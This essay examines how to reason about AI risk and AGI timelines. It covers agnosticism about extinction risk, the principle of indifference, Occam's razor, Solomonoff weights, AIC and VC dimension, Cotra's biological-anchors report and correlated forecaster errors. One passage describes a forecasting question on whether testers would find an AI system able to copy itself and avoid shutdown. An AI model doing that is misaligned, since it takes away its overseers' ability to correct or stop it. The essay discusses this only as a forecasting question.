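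In August 2026 he accused people who fear AI of hiding a low estimate of the danger. In *Mistakes in financial economics* he tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if prices fall far enough. He argues that in most bad scenarios the options would pay out during a period of great alarm before everyone dies. Since few of these people buy them, he suspects that deep down they know AI "really won't be that bad after all", which he calls "words to live by".

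The test is poor evidence of what they believe. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen was answering, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Someone with that view might well doubt that markets will panic in time. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Cowen's post is better evidence of what he believes himself, since he endorses the low estimate.

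Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, because they use uncertainty to draw a conclusion about what a government can justify. They can also answer Alexander's coronavirus example. Earlier viruses had spread between people, so officials could point to past cases to justify a quarantine.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice still depends on some beliefs about the risk. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. They discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but leave underestimation aside because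 they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for a government, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate. Kapoor later discussed such estimates on the Tech Policy Podcast under the heading "your guess is as good as anyone's", and if that is right, a guess near zero has no better support than one of 10%.

### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

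Alexander also says that people who claim to be totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. If they give a different number, they must have some reason other than uncertainty, and should explain it.

The rule is a case of the *principle of indifference*, which gives each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n if you have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities, even when your evidence stays the same. If the possibilities are that AGI arrives before 2050 or that it arrives later (counting "never" as later), the principle gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2050. Splitting the earlier period at 2030 raises that chance to 67%. Splitting the later period at 2100 instead lowers it to 33%.

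Dividing time into small, equal pieces doesn't help, because people can measure the wait for AGI in different ways. Suppose you are sure that AGI is between 5 and 80 years away and have no other information. What is the chance that it arrives within 20 years?

| What you treat as equally likely | Calculation | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of arrival | (20 − 5) / (80 − 5) | 20% |
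| Every doubling of the wait (5–10, 10–20, 20–40 and 40–80 years) | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Every speed of progress, if the distance left is fixed | (1/5 − 1/20) / (1/5 − 1/80) | 80% |

Each row looks neutral to someone who thinks in those units. Lindy's law depends on the choice in the middle row.

The 50% rule works for a statement like "bloxors are greeblic". If you don't know what either word means, you can't tell the statement from its negation, so you have no reason to think one more probable than the other. But people understand the statement that AI will kill everyone this century, and they know it is much more specific than its negation. The rule also contradicts itself when applied to several statements at once. "America will build the first AGI", "China will build it" and "someone else will build it" cannot each have a 50% chance, because only one of them can be true.

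Alexander's objection to counting scenarios therefore applies to his own rule. Dividing the future into "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't" also counts scenarios, but two instead of a hundred. Assigning equal chances requires a reason, and a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell provides one. A jewel is hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and neither the thief nor the detectives know which. They can reasonably start by giving each bust one chance in six, because they know how the uncertainty came about.

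Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI himself. In the same post he gives a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and says he reached that number after a lot of thought. He is right that Cowen needs an argument for a low number, but someone who answers 50% needs one too. An agnostic who spreads credence over the possibilities can accept this and defend a particular way of dividing it. An agnostic who holds a range doesn't have to choose a single number, and can keep everything from 20% to 80% in the example above.

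### How an agnostic can respond to evidence

In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell lists several bases for estimating existential risk, such as humanity's record of survival, expert opinion, and the arguments about each danger. He doesn't know which is best, so he gives some weight to all of them, including those that yield a disturbingly high risk. He arrives at a 0.1% to 5% chance of a global existential catastrophe this century, from any cause, and leans towards 1%, though he admits the numbers are basically made up.

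As with the comparison to successor species, a pessimistic method can account for most of the combined risk even when it has little weight. If one method puts the risk at 10%, an agnostic can only reach a combined risk below 0.1% by giving that method less than 1% weight, and someone that sure the method is wrong is hardly agnostic about it. Chappell compares the result to living near a nuclear power station. He would expect the probability of a disaster there to be below 0.1%, but would still want the station to employ safety engineers.

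His method still partly has the problem with the principle of indifference, since adding optimistic methods to the list would reduce the weight of each pessimistic one. But it requires an agnostic to say which methods she trusts and how much. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), Chappell asks the same of philosophers who dismiss the danger. He often can't tell whether they are confident that the risk is negligible, or think we should ignore it even if it isn't.

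Someone who spreads credence across outcomes can update on evidence like any other forecaster, and so can someone who holds a range of probabilities, by updating both ends. But a range from 0 to 100% stays the same after any evidence short of proof, so holding it has the same effect as ignoring the evidence.

An agnostic who assigns no probability has no number to update, but she can still name observations that would change the policy she supports. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this when they say that risk estimates could in theory become reliable and that governments should become more responsive to new evidence, although they leave the details for later essays.

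Cowen comes closer to ignoring evidence when he advises readers to pull away from long arguments about the danger. Mowshowitz objects that this excludes the arguments about how AI works and what it is likely to do. Cowen distrusts stories of destruction because people can tell them whether or not AI is dangerous. This reason does not apply to an experiment whose result would probably differ if AI were safe.

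## Whether a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true

People who extrapolate AI trends and people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology both claim their forecast is simpler. Simplicity supports a forecast only if simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, or at least predict better.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue that there is no good reason to believe a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true.

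### The case against Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski mostly write about missing data. They discuss Occam's razor because Shane Legg and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter used it in 2007 to define intelligence for people, animals and machines.

Dominitz and Manski first object that nobody has defined simplicity precisely. They find modern maxims, such as "prefer the simplest explanation", just as imprecise as the medieval "Plurality should not be posited without necessity". People seem to interpret simplicity very differently, and Dominitz and Manski suspect that superintelligent machines would too.

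They also know of no serious basis for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side everywhere, as when elementary particles combine to form molecules, planets and galaxies. This is a weak example, because a complicated object can have a simple explanation. Physicists describe both galaxies and particles with a fairly short list of laws.

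American election polls commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. The simplest assumption is that everyone else would have answered the same way, but it could easily be wrong, and contacting more people doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep refusing. Anyone who treats AI Impacts' date of 2042 as the view of AI researchers as a whole is making the same assumption about the many who didn't reply.

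The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that scientists have to choose somewhat arbitrarily among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and that simplicity is a relevant consideration. Dominitz and Manski also object that he never explained why scientists should choose one, when they could give a prediction for each plausible hypothesis. For example, a government that can't tell whether AI progress will slow in 2028 could work out how much electricity data centres would need in either case.

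A common defence of the razor, that every extra assumption is another chance to be wrong, works when one hypothesis adds assumptions to another, as in Carlsmith's argument. It doesn't work for comparing a trend that continues with one that bends in 2028, because the two contradict each other, so neither is the other plus an extra assumption. The same reasoning can even favour the more complicated hypothesis. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so the claim that the true curve is quadratic is at least as probable as the claim that it is straight.

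### Weighting hypotheses by their length

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave simplicity an exact definition in the early 1960s. Write each hypothesis as a computer program that produces its predictions, and count the program's length in bits. A hypothesis that takes n bits then gets the weight

weight = 2⁻ⁿ

which is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. These weights are called algorithmic probabilities. As evidence comes in, programs that predict it badly lose weight to the others. Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more according to these weights.

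This answers two of Dominitz and Manski's objections. The definition is exact, and nobody has to pick a single hypothesis, because every program that fits the evidence keeps some weight.

It also gives a reason to penalise length. There are infinitely many hypotheses, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero along any list of them. Only a finite number of programs have any given length, so very long programs must get very little probability in total. But this doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses is more likely. Someone could consistently give one 500-bit program a higher probability than one 20-bit program.

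The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that forecast A takes 20 bits in some programming language and forecast B takes 30. The 10-bit advantage makes A 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as B. But a second language could have a short command for B's main idea and none for A's, so that A takes 30 bits and B takes 20. B would then be 1,024 times as probable as A, although the forecasts and the evidence are the same. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language that makes it complex.

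Defenders of algorithmic probability reply that enough evidence will outweigh the choice of language, and they have a theorem to support this. You can run a program from one general-purpose language in another by adding a translator, so a hypothesis's length in the two languages can't differ by more than the length of the translator. That limit stays the same however much evidence arrives. Suppose B is true, and a forecaster who uses the first language starts at odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. If each independent piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of B, she will be 95% sure of B after nine pieces. But translators can be long, and if she had to overcome a 1,000-bit disadvantage, she would need 631 such pieces just to reach even odds.

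Solomonoff wanted to predict the next symbol in a long sequence, where each new symbol provides more evidence. People who forecast AGI have results from a few dozen AI models and no past case of AGI, so their choice of language for describing hypotheses can still determine the answer.

### Penalising models that can fit anything

Statisticians have a more modest use for simplicity. When they choose between models of the same data, they often use the Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

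AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters that the modeller adjusts to fit the data, and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. The modeller prefers the model with the lowest AIC. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

The penalty is needed because a flexible curve can fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern. New data will have different noise, so the curve will fit them less well. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, ln L therefore overestimates the fit to new data by about one unit per parameter on average, and his formula subtracts this excess.

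The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2k with k ln N, where N is the number of data points, so it penalises parameters more heavily when N is at least 8.

A growth curve with a ceiling has one more parameter than an exponential. If both fit 15 data points equally well, the usual way of converting AIC into odds favours the exponential by 2.7 to 1, and the Bayesian criterion favours it by 3.9 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would then give the exponential a probability of 73% or 79%. Both advantages are far smaller than a 10-bit advantage in Solomonoff's scheme.

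Bayes' rule penalises flexible hypotheses even without a special formula. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. For ten tosses, the unknown-bias hypothesis gives each possible number of heads the same chance, 1 in 11 or about 9%. The fair-coin hypothesis gives five heads a 25% chance and nine heads a 1% chance. Five heads would therefore favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, and nine would favour the biased coin by 9 to 1.

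Getting five heads supports the fair-coin hypothesis because its prediction was more definite and came true. This doesn't require assuming that fair coins are more common than biased ones. Forecasts for the years after 2028 can't yet gain support in this way.

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's work to explain why scientists are right to care about simplicity. They argued that a simpler model can be expected to predict new data more accurately because it is less likely to have fitted noise, even if it is no more likely to be true.

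The new data have to be of the same kind as the old. Suppose a doctor measures a boy every few months between the ages of four and ten. The points will lie near a straight line that rises by about six centimetres a year. That line would score better on AIC than a wavy curve, and it would be the sensible choice for predicting more measurements at those ages. But if the doctor extended the line to age thirty, it would put the boy's height at more than two and a half metres. People who extend AI trends to AGI are also predicting outside the range they have observed.

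Forster and Sober discussed a loophole in penalties like these. After seeing the data, someone can draw a complicated curve through every point and present it as a model with no adjustable parameters, which fits perfectly and gets no penalty. In a preliminary follow-up paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), Sterkenburg answers a version of this problem for statistical learning theory. He says the theory's guarantees apply only to models chosen before seeing the data.

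METR described the exponential AI trend in March 2025, after measuring the models that lie on it, so those models are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The models released since then are a fairer test, and the leading ones have mostly been on or above the trend line.

### Simplicity as a means to reliable prediction

Sterkenburg also defends simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. He argues from statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of how programs learn from examples.

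One of his examples is a conservation project to count the sea bass in a river. An underwater camera photographs whatever swims past, and someone labels a sample of the pictures as sea bass or not. Each picture is described by two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, so it becomes a point in a square. A program then picks the line or curve that separates sea bass from everything else with the fewest mistakes on the labelled pictures. The question is when the project can expect the program to do about as well on new pictures.

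How strongly a perfect score counts as evidence depends on how many patterns of labels the permitted curves could have matched. Straight lines can divide three points in all eight possible ways, as long as the points don't lie in a row, but no set of four points can be divided in every possible way by straight lines. They therefore have a Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of 3. A set of curves that could match any labels would have made no mistakes even if the labels had been random, so its perfect score would not be evidence of a real pattern.

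Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the project can have a general guarantee only if the VC dimension is finite. The guaranteed limit on the gap between the error rates on old and new pictures is proportional to

√((d − ln δ) / m)

where d is the VC dimension, m is the number of labelled pictures and δ is the chance of the guarantee failing. If the project accepts a 5% chance of failure, a set of curves with a VC dimension of 100 needs about 17 times as many pictures as straight lines do for the same guarantee.

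People who want reliable predictions from limited data have a reason to use a simple set of hypotheses, even if the world is complicated. For example, if no straight line separates sea bass from other fish, a classifier that uses one will probably have a high error rate on the labelled pictures, and the researchers will know to try something else.

Dominitz and Manski quote Sterkenburg's remark that he doesn't assume the true hypothesis is simple, and count his argument among the practical reasons for simplicity in machine learning. But Sterkenburg thinks he has given a reason based on accuracy, not just convenience. He also attaches conditions that they leave out. The guarantee is only that the program will probably find nearly the best of the permitted curves, and even the best may be bad. Someone who simplified as far as possible would permit only one curve and learn nothing from the pictures.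 People have to use what they already know about fish to limit how far they simplify.

The argument is also about sets of hypotheses rather than individual ones. Sterkenburg cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that he would have got the same results from any equally small set, however complicated its members. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no observations and a wrong hypothesis matches each by luck half the time, so that it has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20. The chance that at least one hypothesis matches them all is about 0.1% in a list of a thousand such hypotheses and about 61% in a list of a million. A perfect match is impressive if somebody wrote a short list before seeing the data.

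Counting parameters can also be misleading. The waves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but they can match every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The 2026 paper extends the argument to people who don't want to commit to one simple set of hypotheses. They can rank many sets from simple to complex and accept a more complex one only if it reduces the errors enough. Sterkenburg considers 100 sets, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis is already in the 25th set, the guaranteed limit on error is about half what it would be without the ranking. If it first appears in the last set, the limit is about 2% worse. So preferring simplicity can improve the guarantee a lot, and weakens it only slightly if the truth turns out to be complicated.

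Sterkenburg is replying to the philosopher John Norton, who argues that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for facts about the subject. Norton says preferring straight lines works when we have reason to think the process behind the data produces straight lines. Sterkenburg agrees that such knowledge helps people choose a better ranking of hypotheses, but thinks they have reason to use a ranking even when they aren't sure it matches the world.

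His guarantees require each new case to be an independent draw from the same source as the old ones, as may be roughly true of fish in one river. The years after 2026 don't meet this condition, because each generation of AI builds on the last and companies keep changing their methods. The argument gives some support to simple rules for questions that come up repeatedly under similar conditions, such as how the next few models will score on an existing test, but hardly any to a date for AGI.

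AI is also an awkward example for anyone using Occam's razor to predict AI's future. Sterkenburg acknowledges that extremely flexible models can learn well without an explicit penalty for complexity, which the classical theory struggles to explain.

### Two forecasts in two vocabularies

The problem with programming languages also affects forecasts written in ordinary words. In METR's vocabulary, the first position takes one sentence: the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. A forecaster who used that vocabulary to describe AI as an ordinary technology would have to add that long time horizons don't quickly change the economy, and explain what delays each industry.

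Economic historians can describe the second position just as briefly by saying that AI will spread like electricity. In their vocabulary, the fast forecast needs extra claims, such as that AI will do its own research and that a few companies will pull ahead.

These differences would be enormous if people scored them as Solomonoff proposed. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,024 terms of equal length, so each term takes 10 bits to specify. Someone who needs one extra term to state a forecast would have to consider it 1,024 times less probable. Raising a sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of only 333, so the choice of a single word could make a bigger difference than the whole disagreement.

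Whether a forecast looks simple can depend on the measure used to state it. Imagine a measure that equals the time horizon until 2028 and then counts each doubling of the time horizon as two. If this measure keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time horizon starts doubling half as fast in 2028, so someone who uses the new measure can call the slowdown a simple continuation. We could reply that our measure is more natural because the new one changes in 2028 for no reason. But someone who had grown up with the new measure could say the same about ours, which, from their point of view, starts counting two doublings as one in 2028. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of puzzle famous in the 1950s.

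The best reason to prefer the ordinary measure is that similar measures have been useful before. But then the forecast gets its support from that record rather than from simplicity, which is close to Norton's view. METR's terms have a short record of predicting which software tasks AI can do, and the terms of economic history have a longer record of describing how organisations adopt new machines. Neither has a record on the main disagreement between the two positions, which is whether AI that can do long software tasks will soon transform everything else.

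### What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) suggests that people on opposite sides of the dispute over AI risk also start from different but equally simple descriptions of the world. In the study, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the eleven concerned participants were all experts in the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

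| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The groups stayed far apart, and many participants said the other side's arguments were not why they had changed their estimates. (Lohn's figures are from before the exchange.) The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the groups can't have disagreed because they lacked information or hadn't heard opposing views, since so much exposure to both would then have changed their estimates more. He is probably right about these participants, although people chosen because they disagree strongly may be harder to persuade than most.

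The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. For each question, they estimated how likely a yes was and how high they would put the risk after a yes. In an example of a failed question from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public copy of the data and code, Eve gives AI catastrophe a 3% chance. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would still put the risk at 3% if it happened, so neither answer would change her estimate.

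One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one of the twenty percentage points between them.

This is a fairly normal result for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that scholars who completed one came away with a deeper understanding of the problem more often than with a clear winner. The paper includes only scholars who finished, so it may make the method look better than it is.

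The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

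The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each idea can be stated in one sentence, so Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer either one.

The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to think were of little use for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute did not calculate how much of the gap this explains, but simple arithmetic suggests that it can't easily explain all of it. Suppose a sceptic would put the risk at 20% if the concerned group's argument were sound and at zero if it weren't. To reach the sceptics' median of 0.12%, she would have to give the argument only a 0.6% chance of being sound. If she gave it a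 10% chance, her estimate would be 2%, about 17 times that median. The sceptics' 30% estimate for the next thousand years also makes it unlikely that they dismissed every multi-step argument about AI. Their belief that change will be slow probably explains more of the gap.

The two groups could reason in the same way and still reach forecasts this far apart. If catastrophe requires six steps, someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 20%, while someone who gives each 33% gets about 0.12%. They would learn more from discussing the steps one at a time than from arguing about whether long arguments deserve any trust.

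## Whether the sources behind AI forecasts are independent

If we can't choose between AI forecasts by their simplicity, agreement between sources might still help, but only if the sources don't share their mistakes. If two friends set their watches by the same slow clock, hearing from both that it is noon is no more convincing than hearing it from one.

### What shared error does to agreement

Suppose n forecasters each estimate when AGI will arrive, and each typically misses by σ years. The correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n forecasts then typically misses by

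σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With independent errors, this would be σ/√n. Comparing the two formulas shows how many independent forecasters would be equally accurate:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ (about 1.7 here), where ρ is the correlation.

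Shared errors also make a group of forecasts look more accurate than it is. If each forecaster typically misses by ten years, two independent forecasts will typically be 14 years apart, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 will be nine years apart. But the average of five independent forecasts typically misses by 4.5 years, and the average of five correlated ones by about eight. Someone who judges the two groups by how closely their forecasts agree will therefore trust the less accurate group.

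The same correction applies to credences. Three independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 10% prior to 75%. If all three rest on the same body of data, they count as one source and raise it only to 25%. If their errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6, they raise it to about 33%.

### Six anchors and one growth rate

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when AI would become transformative, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, and it became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much.

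For the first part, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Epoch AI's guide to the report describes the six "biological anchors" she used. The lowest is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which she adjusted to about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. The highest is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹.

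Perrin's methods for counting molecules confirmed one another, but these anchors disagree by 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra gave each a weight and mixed them. David Roodman, who reviewed an early draft, mainly criticised this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Mixing treats the anchors as competing estimates, so the uncertainty of the result is about as wide as the spread between them. Statisticians with several independent measurements of one quantity usually weight each by its precision, and get an answer more precise than any single measurement. Doing that here would have made the forecast look much too certain, because five of the six anchors use the same estimate of how much computation a brain performs.

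All six anchors also depend on nearly the same answer to the second part of the question. To answer it, Cotra forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and about 8% by 2030.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander thinks the report's anchors held up well. The one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that can plan over hours or days, is near the middle of the range, and using it alone barely changes the forecast. Cotra was also nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

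The table shows what this does to each anchor. It starts from the 10²³ operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and keeps growth constant. (Cotra's model lets growth slow down, so its dates are later.)

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed | Wait at 3.6-fold growth | Wait at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 9 years | 5 years |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of seconds to minutes | 15% | 10³² | 16 years | 9 years |
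| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | 18 years | 10 years |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 21 years | 11 years |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of weeks to decades | 20% | 10³⁷ | 25 years | 14 years |
| All of evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 32 years | 17 years |

(The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.)

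Correcting the growth rate shortens the wait by 46% for every anchor. Adding a dozen more anchors would not have helped Cotra find the mistake, because each would have used the same growth rate.

About three quarters of the error in that rate, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas the later figure was 200%. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. By 2019, the best model needed only a 44th of the computation used in 2012 to reach the same performance, a halving about every 16 months. She also had figures showing that the time software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months, and an older study of six fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

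This looks like triangulation, and Cotra even noticed that her sources all measured progress on narrow problems with clear benchmarks. She thought this shared weakness would make progress look too fast, so she assumed a longer halving time of two to three years. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have easy discoveries to make, than on tasks as easy as the one Hernandez and Brown had used. The shared bias had therefore made progress look too slow, and her correction increased the error.

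Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. In an early critique, the blogger nostalgebraist cited that admission as an example of how a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, objected that the model used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Uncertainty about a shared input doesn't average out across anchors, so ranges would have given early dates a higher probability.

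In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander is encouraged that correcting two inputs produces a forecast that "matches the current vibes". This match is weaker support for 2030 than it seems, because people had less reason to look for further errors once the model gave the date they expected. One reader suspected that something similar had happened in 2020. If Cotra had set algorithmic progress correctly, the reader thought, social pressure would have led her to adjust another input until the model returned to the 2050s. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose the figure for algorithmic progress, since she had almost no other studies to use. The reader pointed out that Cotra had found several other ways to shorten the forecast when she later revised it.

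### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects the whole approach of forecasting AGI from the amount of a resource the brain uses. The essay opens with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky compares such forecasts to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AGI will arrive when computers use 20 watts. He doubts that we can use such amounts to predict when engineers will learn to build something as intelligent as the brain.

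If he is right, the number of forecasts that start from the brain is no reason to trust them, because they share one doubtful premise. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended a more modest use of the report in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model is a brute-force method, so the date when it becomes affordable can be a rough upper limit on when AGI arrives. On this reading, the report can be useful even if its anchors disagree or AGI arrives decades before 2050.

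By 2026 the new paradigm had not appeared, and existing methods had improved faster than Cotra expected. Alexander still gives Yudkowsky credit for reasoning that AGI could arrive early in either of two ways. If existing methods have a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and a new invention has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Anyone who models only the first route will therefore give a date that is too late. The independence of the two routes makes early AGI more likely without requiring any two sources to agree.

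### Estimates that agree for different reasons

Alexander's correction depends on how fast algorithms improve, and three estimates of that rate are similar. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithms improve fourfold each year, which means halving every six months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly improvement, which means halving every seven and a half months. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the three estimates measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that they are right.

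Gundlach's figure is for the fall in the cost of running a model, most of which the post attributes to developers using their best models to train smaller ones. Amodei's guess may count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers then find ways to keep them all in use, he might count the engineering as a better algorithm, while somebody else counts the chips as extra compute.

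Epoch AI's figure is high because the transformer outperforms the design it replaced by a wider margin as models grow. If the transformer is N times as efficient as that design at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, Epoch AI's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

The post also checks its argument against a small model called nanochat, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, so the cost halved about every nine months. That seems to support the other three estimates, but the drop combines several gains, which the post roughly estimates as sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better training data, fivefold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering.

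The post suggests that the core learning algorithm alone has improved by about 30% a year since 2018, the rate Cotra assumed. Its author admits having no experience training language models, and the figure leaves out better data, which also reduces the compute needed for training. How wrong Cotra was therefore depends partly on what counts as algorithmic progress.

The explanation of Epoch AI's figure comes from MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so the post and the paper count as one source on this point. MIT FutureTech found that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. If developers ran short of money for data centres, growth in compute and growth in efficiency would therefore slow together, and a forecast that multiplies the two as separate inputs would predict too much progress.

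### Forecasters who read one another

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, and less to events. One of the people she thanked was Kokotajlo, who now publishes some of the earliest dates. She wrote that most of her social circle already believed in short timelines. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, though she thought almost everyone else in the world would have called them too early. She also felt pressure not to revise her dates by much, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

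Many forecasters extrapolate measurements from METR, where Cotra now works. In 2025, Greenblatt extended a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites AI revenue and the METR graph as its first two pieces of evidence for why people had changed their forecasts. The AI Futures Project also relies on the METR graph.

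Forecasters who share this much evidence tend to revise their forecasts together. In early 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

A new model is evidence, so everyone who hears about it should update their forecasts. But a reader would be wrong to count each update as separate news. If forecasts from a survey, a forecasting platform and a trend model all move five years earlier after the same release, the reader has learned about one release and how three groups interpret it.

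Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree despite sharing evidence, so sharing evidence doesn't make two people's errors identical. It also makes their disagreement informative, because the remaining gap probably comes from their priors or judgement. Another shared dataset is unlikely to close that gap.

### Which arguments circulate

Forecasters can also share an error because they have all heard the same selection of arguments. People who find the danger from AI plausible are more likely to make a career of studying it. Neuroscientists and engineers who find the idea silly usually go back to other work, and very few spend years on a rebuttal.

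Suppose ten good arguments exist on each side, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 favouring its side. Someone who started at 50% and heard all twenty would stay there. But if people have found and publicised only eight from one side and two from the other, a reader who starts at 50% and multiplies the ratios gets odds of 64 to 1, or more than 98%. She weighs each argument correctly but ends up badly wrong because she doesn't consider how the arguments reached her.

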